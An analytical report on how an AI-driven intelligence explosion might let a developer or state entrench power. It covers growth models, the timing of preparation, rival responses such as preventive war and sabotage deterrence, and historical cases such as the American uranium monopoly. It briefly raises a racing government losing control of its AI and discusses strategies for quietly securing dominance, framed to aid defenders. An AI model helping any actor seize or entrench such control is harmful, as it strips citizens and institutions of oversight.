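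Ord's main argument concerns the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Continuous equations leave this out, although each generation might last months. If generations can't become shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period, so there is no singularity however much each one adds. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers doubled computing speed in two years and then worked twice as fast, the next doublings would take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity as the normal form of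 an explosive feedback loop.

The generation time also affects how many generations behind a rival is. If each generation takes three months, a rival three months behind is one generation behind, and may have matched the leader's current model by the time the next one is ready. If each generation takes a week, the same rival is 13 generations behind. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of automated AI research, because it makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

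No such curve can steepen forever. Once the leader reaches a physical or practical limit, the rival keeps improving until it reaches the same limit, and the multiple between them falls back towards 1. The insurmountable lead expected by some of the experts Amadori and colleagues surveyed would therefore last only as long as the acceleration. To gain permanent control, the leader would have to use its lead to secure a more durable advantage before its rivals reached the same limit.

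### The condition on research returns

Tadepalli defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress without more compute or human researchers. Progress accelerates only if the growing number of AI researchers more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The most prominent statement of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential academics in AI, co-wrote it with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper concludes that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one.

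In their model, software quality A improves at a rate of A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the effective research workforce, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra researchers, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The rate is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is Ord's starting equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β.

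Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from historical work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

Those estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as at the start.

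The same figures show how a three-month lead would grow between developers with equal chips. At the start, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.6. By month 17, it has completed almost four doublings in the previous three months, so it is ahead by a factor of about 14. The ninth doubling takes only half a month, for which the simple formula would give a factor of 64, but the leader would have to keep up that pace for a full three months to get that far ahead.

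The leader would also start with a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that might take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that AI of expert quality would cost no more to run than today's AI. Even the low estimate of 2 million far exceeds the few thousand people such companies employ.

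The estimates of r are much less certain than the algebra. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90 per cent intervals reach well below 1 (0.73 to 2.09, and 0.38 to 2.71), and the third only just excludes it (1.07 to 3.21). Their data also come from years when developers were buying chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from compute, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

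How long the acceleration could last is just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, ran many simulations with randomly varied assumptions, including one, estimated from interviews, about how far software can improve before reaching its effective limits. In a reply to a critic, one author accepted that the range for this assumption should have been much wider, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided about whether an intelligence explosion can happen at all.

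### What preparation adds to speed

A leader needs time as well as capability. The following simple model of preparation uses invented numbers, and no study has proposed or tested it. Suppose entrenching control takes 36 months of work at today's pace, and rivals and institutions have a response window of six months.

A sudden gain that makes the leader's work four times as fast cuts the 36 months to nine. The attempt still fails because the rivals can act three months before the leader finishes. If the leader had already done 18 months of the work before the gain arrived, the remaining 18 would take 4.5 months and the attempt would succeed. A tenfold gain would let even an unprepared leader finish in time, after 3.6 months.

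That last result depends on speeding up every part of the work. Some parts are hard to speed up, such as pouring concrete, passing a law or waiting for a supplier's existing contracts to expire. If 12 of the 36 months go to work that can't be sped up, a tenfold gain cuts the other 24 to 2.4, for a total of 14.4 months. The attempt then fails, because that is more than twice the six-month response window. Doing the slow and fast work at the same time would help only a little, since the slow work alone would still take 12 months, however large the gain in capability.

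| Speed-up | Work that AI cannot speed up | Work done before the gain | Time needed after the gain | Result against a six-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | None | None | 9 months | Fails |
| 4 times | None | 18 months | 4.5 months | Succeeds |
| 10 times | None | None | 3.6 months | Succeeds |
| 10 times | 12 months | None | 14.4 months | Fails |
| 10 times | 12 months | 12 months of the fast work | 13.2 months | Fails |
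| 10 times | 12 months | All 12 months of the slow work | 2.4 months | Succeeds |

The leaders in the last two rows both prepared for a year. One did work that AI could later have done in five weeks, and the other did work that AI could not have sped up. After a tenfold gain, each month of work done in advance saves a full month if AI can't speed up that work, but only about three days if it can.

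Sudden gains therefore make preparing the slow parts more valuable and preparing the rest less valuable. At today's pace, a leader that had finished all the slow work would still need 24 months and would fail. After a tenfold gain, it would succeed only if it had done that work in advance. Anyone watching for early signs of entrenchment would learn more from land purchases, long contracts and changes in legal authority than from a developer's plans or software, which the developer could produce quickly when needed.

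The model starts the rivals' six months when the gain arrives, which is an important assumption in the leader's favour because 18 months of preparation might alert them long before that. Preparation helps the leader most when it looks like ordinary business, or when those who recognise it cannot do anything about it. If they can, they may take preventive action against the leader before the gain arrives.

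### Buying what others do not yet value

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a leader could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by securing scarce assets before others recognised their importance. It might obtain rare minerals, semiconductor materials, or the best sites for generating electricity by buying land or negotiating exclusive rights. It might build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear but a physical presence is hard to remove. It could also file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation.

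Most of these are early investments in things that take a long time to obtain. An AI system might design a power station in an afternoon, but the developer would still need a site for it. Before the gain, an owner who doesn't know what a site will be worth may sell it for an ordinary price, so the leader needs foresight more than wealth. After the gain, the same owner could refuse to sell or demand a share of the proceeds.

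The argument is weaker for resources whose value everyone already knows. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are already investing more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A buyer trying to corner the market in chips or electricity would therefore face well-funded competitors and well-informed sellers. Less obvious assets might still be cheap, such as a permit, a grid connection or a place on a committee that drafts technical standards. A government could later cancel a private company's rights to any of these, but if the leader were itself a government, it would face no such threat at home. MacAskill and Moorhouse list possibilities but do not estimate how much such a strategy would cost or how often it would work.

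They argue more broadly that technological progress does not speed up everything equally. They think AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, and they ask readers to imagine the century from 1925 with the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In another version, they speed up all of history tenfold, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

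Ordinary procedure is slow even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Greater intelligence would not have shortened the notice period, but someone with the authority could have changed the rule beforehand.

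### Diffusion, theft and limited compute

In practice, a rival would copy whatever it could from the leader, which the analysis so far has left out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so a wider gap gives the follower more to copy and speeds up its progress.

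In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. If the leader stops advancing altogether, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer and eventually has to rely on its own slower research. A leader could therefore divert its computing power from research to consolidating control and stay ahead for longer than its original lead. The 12-month figure is only illustrative, because Gan chose the inputs to match a published scenario and did not measure them.

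Diffusion also limits how far ahead a leader can get, but the limit rises with the leader's speed. At steady speeds, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where v is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If v is already several times a, a leader that becomes ten times faster would have a gap roughly ten times as wide. It could widen the gap further by keeping its methods secret, which would reduce δ. Paul Christiano's objection that technologies usually spread still applies, but diffusion would have to speed up along with the research to keep the gap from growing.

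*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a stronger case for the followers. It cites Brundage and Werner's view that diminishing returns make pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up with it, and adds that a follower can use its competitors' models. Followers can also steal models, so a developer that cannot protect its trained model files from a very well-resourced thief may never get far ahead, because a competitor with enough skill and computing power can run the stolen copy.

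These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could hold a large lead for years, but they are weaker over a few months of very rapid progress. Competitors cannot learn from the answers of a model that its developer uses only internally. A stolen model also stops improving unless the thief can improve it. If capability doubles every half-month and the thief needs a month to get the copy running, the leader's model will by then be four times as capable as the copy. To stay closer than that, the thief would need continuing access to the leader's systems.

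Limited compute could prevent the sudden gain. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must grow that fast, since small experiments can sometimes predict results at a larger scale. Large training runs, which can take three months or more, could also slow the gain, although developers can improve an existing model without starting again.

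A shortage of chips would give bargaining power to whoever owned them, so it would not necessarily spread power more evenly. But an intelligence explosion that also required advances in chip design and manufacture would involve far more people. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power within one country or company, and an explosion involving the whole chain of production to spread it across many countries and industries. In that case, the need for better chips would make a sudden gain less likely and also make it harder for one company to keep the benefits to itself.

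### Leaders who prepare nothing

The preparation model describes someone with a plan, but the opportunists Forethought worries about would have no plan until they saw a clear chance. With a fourfold gain, such an opportunist would need nine months and would fail. With a tenfold gain, he would need 3.6 months if nothing slowed him down, leaving 2.4 months to notice the opportunity and decide whether to act.

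Sudden gains are particularly dangerous in the hands of opportunists, because they give people who would never have spent years working for control a chance to entrench it. Slow steps, such as construction and contracting, are particularly effective obstacles to these people. A planner can complete those steps in advance, but someone who thinks of entrenching control only after the gain must wait for them.

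A leader can be well prepared to entrench control without having planned to. A frontier developer buys chips, reserves electricity and sells its systems to ministries because these are good business. Forethought notes that heads of state and AI executives have immediate reasons to want AI that obeys them personally, whether or not they intend to seize power later. After a sudden capability gain, an opportunist might find that his organisation had already done most of the slow preparation for legitimate reasons.

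An investigator who searches for a plot could therefore miss the danger. A more useful question would be what an organisation could do with the positions it already holds if its AI became ten times as effective next month. Honest companies would dislike the question because it treats a successful supplier much like a conspirator, but a regulator could ask it without accusing anyone. If most potential usurpers plan patiently rather than seize sudden opportunities, removing those opportunities will achieve less, and watching for slow preparation will matter more.

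### The same clock for safeguards

Those who want to prevent entrenchment also have slow and fast work to do. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the rivals' six months consist of two months of analysis and four months of hearings, votes and notice periods. Even with AI that speeds up their analysis tenfold, they would need 4.2 months. This is too slow to stop a leader who needs 3.6 months, let alone one who has already done the slow work and needs 2.4.

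Now suppose the legislature has agreed in advance on emergency powers that reduce the four months to one. With the same AI, the rivals can respond in 1.2 months and stop either leader. Without that AI they need three months, which is fast enough to stop the unprepared leader but not the prepared one. Defenders therefore need both the legal groundwork and access to good AI when they have to respond, and only the groundwork takes years to arrange.

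Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without calculations. They argue that checks on power "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so they would come too late if work began only when the capabilities arrived. They propose that governments require companies to report how far they have automated their research, write emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, and arrange ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Governments could then activate these measures as evidence emerged.

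Some defensive work can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which makes little sense if AI is about to do it much faster. Similarly, defenders could leave much of the detailed analysis of a company's contracts to future AI systems, if they already have the right to see the contracts. But leaders have to be chosen earlier, because terms of office last for years and replacing a chief executive can take months. The people in charge when a sudden gain arrives will probably stay in charge throughout.

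Safeguards can also lengthen the leader's path. In the example, the rivals need only six months, so no speed-up would be enough if the leader had to complete a compulsory step that takes seven months and that no AI can shorten. Ord mentions monthly limits on how much capability may increase, and enforced pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels. Such rules would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and they would stop only a leader who could not ignore or repeal them. Chan and colleagues add that a badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

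A deadline that is strict enough today may also become too lenient later. In Gan's example, both sides pause their AI research while their stocks of chips continue to grow. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need only 8.6 months if it resumed a year later, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. An inspector who took ten months to discover the breach would be in time at the start but too late a year later, even though neither side's AI had improved during that year.

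Uncertainty about who will win gives even powerful people a reason to accept safeguards. It could also support a bargain between states, if they made it early enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whoever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all.

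## Models of how rivals respond

The bargain MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would work only if the winner kept its promise to share after winning, when nobody could force it to. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists modelled this choice long before anyone applied such models to AI.

### The commitment problem

Wars between rational states are puzzling because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Both would do better to divide it according to their strength without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to. States know things about their own strength and resolve that they have reason to misrepresent, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. For example, a rising state and its declining rival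 would both prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but nobody can enforce one (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance).

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. It doesn't have to think its rival is unusually greedy, since any state in the rival's position would have reason to ask for more. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

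In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state, which is behind in AI, would win a fight with probability p now, but only q in the second period, when its rival will have much better AI. The winner keeps the whole prize in each remaining period, and fighting lowers each side's return by c in each of those periods. Fighting now is worth 2(p − c) to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is q − c. The declining state therefore fights now if 2(p − c) is greater than 1 + q − c.

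Suppose c is 0.1, p is 0.7 and q is 0.1. Fighting is worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 1.0, so the state fights even though its rival has offered it everything available today. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, fighting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 1.1, so it accepts the offer.

The result also depends on who benefits more from the later bargain. The example follows Fearon in letting the rising state keep everything the two sides save by not fighting in the second period. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) considers the most that the rising state could credibly promise, which would give those savings to the declining state. Waiting would then be worth 1 + q + c. In the case that led to war, this equals 1.2, so the declining state would be indifferent between fighting and waiting.

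Powell's general finding is that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power in one period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If both states care enough about the future and war destroys a share d of the prize, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d).

| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that makes attack worthwhile |
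|---|---|
| 2 per cent | More than 2 percentage points |
| 10 per cent | More than 11 points |
| 20 per cent | More than 25 points |
| 33 per cent | More than 50 points |
| 50 per cent | No fall is large enough |

On this reasoning, nuclear weapons discourage preventive war because they make it so destructive. Preventive attacks could become more likely when less destructive options, such as sabotage, are available, because a much smaller shift in power would justify them.

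### Suddenness, secrecy and doubt

Adding a third period to the example shows why speed matters. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.1 straight after the first period, fighting at once is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 1.0. If the chance instead falls to 0.55 in the second period and reaches 0.1 only in the third, waiting can be worth up to 1.9, so there is no war. The rising state hands over nine-tenths of the prize in each of the first two periods and takes all of it in the third. Its power grows by the same amount in both cases, but the slower shift gives it time to compensate its rival, and an intelligence explosion would remove that time.

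Concessions can shift power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that bargaining over such concessions need not end in war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when one more concession would shift the balance sharply. Selling computing power to a rival may cause such a shift if a developer needs a certain amount of it to automate AI research. A government could let a rival buy chips for years without much danger and then refuse the shipment that would give the rival enough.

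Complete secrecy would protect the rising state, because a declining state that learned of the shift only afterwards would have lost its chance to fight. Partial secrecy may be more dangerous than openness. In the two-period example, suppose the declining state suspects that its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.1. If the rising state offers the whole first-period prize as compensation, the declining state fights only if it thinks the fall is more than two-thirds likely. But a state hiding a project can't offer compensation for it without revealing it. If the two sides keep dividing the prize 0.7 to 0.3, the declining state will fight once it thinks the fall is more than one-sixth likely.

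A leader might be unable to correct a rival's mistaken estimate, even if it wanted to. Fearon explains that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced how good its army was, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty, since the evidence most likely to convince a rival of its lead might also help the rival copy its methods or attack its data centres.

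Better information does not always prevent war, either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, the kind of inspection that would reassure a rival about an ordinary AI project might persuade it to attack a project that was close to a decisive advantage.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations for war to a race for superintelligence. It concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of war before any state develops it. The models support that conclusion only if states expect a large, rapid shift in power and believe that an attack could prevent it.

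### The case for a lasting democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks democracies should win the race to superintelligence by a wide margin. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024, he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed a large, entrenched army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks it might even overcome nuclear deterrence, if better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

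He has two good arguments for seeking such a lead. The first is that a long lead would leave time for safety. A country two years ahead could spend six months making sure that it could control its systems, whereas a country two months ahead would be afraid to slow down. The second is that a treaty would be too easy to break. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain that lead through a secret crash programme.

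Aschenbrenner proposes offering China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the winners would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. The commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe. He answers that the losers would have no alternative by then. That may be true, but they would see that moment coming and have to decide whether to attack before it arrived. Aschenbrenner expects that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

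Fearon suggests that the rising state could solve this problem by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains. A leader in AI could share its models early, or let a rival's inspectors stop its largest training runs. Either would be more convincing than a promise, but would also use up some of the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to keep for safety.

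The lead is far from certain. Amadori and colleagues observe that advocates of this strategy generally say democracies must attempt it, but don't confidently predict that it will succeed. Aschenbrenner describes China as a formidable competitor and warns that poor security at American laboratories could let it steal what it needs. He also worries that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Much of that worry also applies to whoever controlled the winning democratic project, because its AI systems would be just as obedient and its rivals just as weak.

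### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to stop anyone who tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival racing for a monopoly would have reason to sabotage the project whether or not the rival could control its AI, because the state would otherwise end up at the mercy of either the rival or the AI. Expecting sabotage, states would not try for a monopoly.

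The theory is most persuasive about how vulnerable the target is. A frontier AI project depends on huge data centres, which nobody can currently defend from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. A rival could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks. It could threaten physical strikes as a last resort, although Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. Each side would need to know what the other can do, but they wouldn't need a treaty.

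Whether the threat is credible depends on what the declining state would gain and lose by sabotage. Extending the two-period example, again with invented numbers, gives a rough idea. Successful sabotage keeps the state's chance of winning in the second period at 0.7 instead of 0.1, so success is worth 0.6 of a prize. If the operation has an even chance of working, it is worth 0.3 on average. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would lose the state the equivalent of two periods' prizes. The expected loss is 0.2, so the threat is credible. If retaliation would instead lose it five periods' prizes, the expected loss rises to 0.5, and the leader can reasonably treat the threat as a bluff. Sabotage may also only delay a project. A state that had to repeat the operation seven times, with the same risk each time, would be more likely than not to provoke retaliation.

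Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues value cyberattacks partly because they may leave few signs. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an engineer might mistake sabotage for a fault. But they also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. If the victim blames an attack on faulty software, the attack will delay the victim's project but won't deter it from trying again. A state that proved it had access to a rival's systems would probably lose that access, much as Japan would have weakened its war plans by revealing them.

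Mutual vulnerability could tempt both sides to strike first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful division can hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, for example if it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.7 and the costs total 0.2. A state that loses its data centres could still attack its rival's, so the temptation may be smaller in practice. It would grow if cyber operations came to depend on the AI running in those data centres. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars, and thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

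A rival planning sabotage must also recognise when to act. Satellites can detect the construction of a large data centre, but a software-driven intelligence explosion could take place on chips already installed. On the figures Chan and colleagues use, its first year might look like unusually good ordinary progress. A rival that needed several months to confirm the acceleration and agree on a response could miss its chance. If it acted on the first suspicious sign, it might attack a project that posed no threat and start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

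Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make such mistakes less likely. States would agree in advance on how each side would respond to different provocations, and build data centres far from cities. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI inspectors might one day protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied, although this idea was speculative when the proposal was published. Dangerous projects would still be hard to tell from consumer services, because the same chips can serve customers one week and run AI research the next.

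Even a stable standoff would not last forever. Powell describes states that go to war because deterring an enemy year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff they describe should not continue for decades, and want states to use the time to build up inspections. A standoff would also do little about entrenchment inside a country. Foreign governments might sabotage a project that threatened their survival, but they would have less reason to risk war over a president who used AI only to escape accountability to courts and voters.

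### Racing as a trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If they hold, the paper argues, a government that raced would face three dangers in turn. Its rivals might go to war to stop it. It might lose control of its AI, which would have to improve extremely fast to outclass every other military and AI system. If it avoided both, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over its enemies.

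A government racing to build advanced AI could avoid the danger of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how close it was to succeeding, or thought they were likely to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be no need to race them. They think the project would be too large to hide. If a rival believed it could win, the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Pulling ahead gradually would be no safer, since rivals would see the result coming and have time to intervene.

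One analysis concludes that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the analysis's example of a trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by holding back if it expects the other to do so.

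Those numbers also determine how much trust the two sides need. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability x, holding back is worth 10x to it, and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. It should hold back if x is more than one-ninth, so even a poor inspection system might be good enough. But this depends on how bad it would be to win the race. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 11, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help.

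Katzke and Futerman show how a state might decide to race despite a grave danger. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States refrains, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it decides to build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, and China would need similar confidence in the United States.

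The leaders who decide whether to fight may also escape the losses that war would bring their countries. Powell models a state whose ruling faction takes most of the spoils and is more likely to stay in power if the state wins a war. Suppose the state would win half the time, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and victory raises the faction's chance of staying in office from 50 to 90 per cent. The faction keeps 90 per cent of the state's share if it stays in office and 10 per cent if it doesn't. A united country would accept a peaceful settlement giving it at least 40 per cent of the prize. The faction would insist on about 66 per cent, but the state's opponent would concede no more than 60, so they fight.

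The same could happen in a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power at home as a downside of winning, which it would be for most citizens, but it would give a leader who wanted to entrench himself a reason to race. Restraint between countries may therefore depend on domestic checks on their leaders, because a leader who cannot keep the power for himself has less to gain from winning.

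Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is so rare, which finds that inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal military secrets. Agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not yet part of everyday life. General AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train models across many sites or with much less computing power. Limits on a software-driven intelligence explosion inside a commercial company would also be hard to verify, because much of the equipment and research would have ordinary uses.

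Aschenbrenner's objection about cheating also remains, since a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation within a year is of little use if the cheater needs only six months. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues insist that treaties without a threat of force will fail. These positions are closer than they appear, because inspections could show states when sabotage was unnecessary, and the threat of sabotage could give them a reason to accept inspections.

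### Concentrated control as a protection

Concentrated control over AI might seem attractive as a way to stop dangerous weapons from spreading. Training an AI system of a given ability tends to get cheaper as methods improve, so a small group may later be able to afford a capability that only governments can afford today. If that capability includes a weapon that is cheap to use and very hard to defend against, each additional owner adds to the danger. Suppose each owner independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of using the weapon in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 0.2 per cent with two owners and 63 per cent with a thousand. To prevent the weapon's spread, an authority strong enough to stop others from building it would have to act before the technology became cheap.

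Aschenbrenner accepts part of this argument, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Aschenbrenner fears that stolen AI could help North Korea overcome the limits of its biological weapons programme, and he wants the United States to lead a nonproliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to protect trained models from theft and to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. In their plan, the great powers would keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists while remaining able to sabotage one another. This would limit those capabilities to a few governments without putting a single one in charge, but those governments could still entrench themselves against everyone else.

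The arithmetic also overstates the case for a monopoly by assigning every owner the same chance of doing harm. An owner that nobody can punish may be more willing to use its weapons, and outsiders could not correct its mistakes. Trying to establish a monopoly could also cause a war, since nuclear-armed states would have to accept permanent inferiority or fight while they still could.

Defenders of concentrated power can reply that most people might still live well. If AI made goods and services extremely cheap, the rulers who wanted to could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves, even if others did not. But the public's comfort would depend on the goodwill of rulers who no longer needed its labour, votes or approval. Generous rulers might be able to protect the public by threatening to retaliate against selfish ones, but only if several rulers held power independently.

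The argument is more convincing for narrow controls than for general rule. A government can restrict the few capabilities that would help someone make a biological weapon without also controlling its citizens' news, courts and livelihoods. The controls could also expire unless legislators renewed them, and legislators could let them lapse once society had better defences. If nobody was left who could refuse to renew the controls, whoever held them would have entrenched their power, regardless of the danger the controls were first meant to prevent.

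## Historical cases of securing an advantage before others could act

The United States held a nuclear monopoly of the kind these models describe for four years after the Second World War before losing it. Military coups, Hungary's constitutional changes after 2010 and the record of companies that entered markets first also provide evidence about how much moving first helps. The cases differ most in how long others had to respond.

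| Case | What the leader prepared | What changed suddenly | Time others had | How long the advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly | A secret weapons programme and contracts for uranium | The first atomic bombs, in the summer of 1945 | Years | Four years |
| Military coups | A small group of committed soldiers | Seizure of a headquarters or radio station | Hours or days | Anything from days to decades |
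| Hungary | A disciplined party | A two-thirds majority in April 2010 | About 20 months | 16 years |
| Business pioneers | Patents, supplies and factories | A new product | Often many years | Almost half failed |

### The American nuclear monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's uranium before other countries understood its value. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff searched tens of thousands of documents for deposits in more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. The project hid the spending from Congress by passing tens of millions of dollars through Groves' personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo.

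This is an example of the early buying that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The opportunity was brief. By December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Groves was warning allied officials of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, according to minutes published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

At first the Trust looked like a success. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) told the secretary of war that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of countries already producing it. But he added that the group had only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more, regardless of cost, and that Russia and Argentina had the rest. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its ore unless it completely disregarded the cost.

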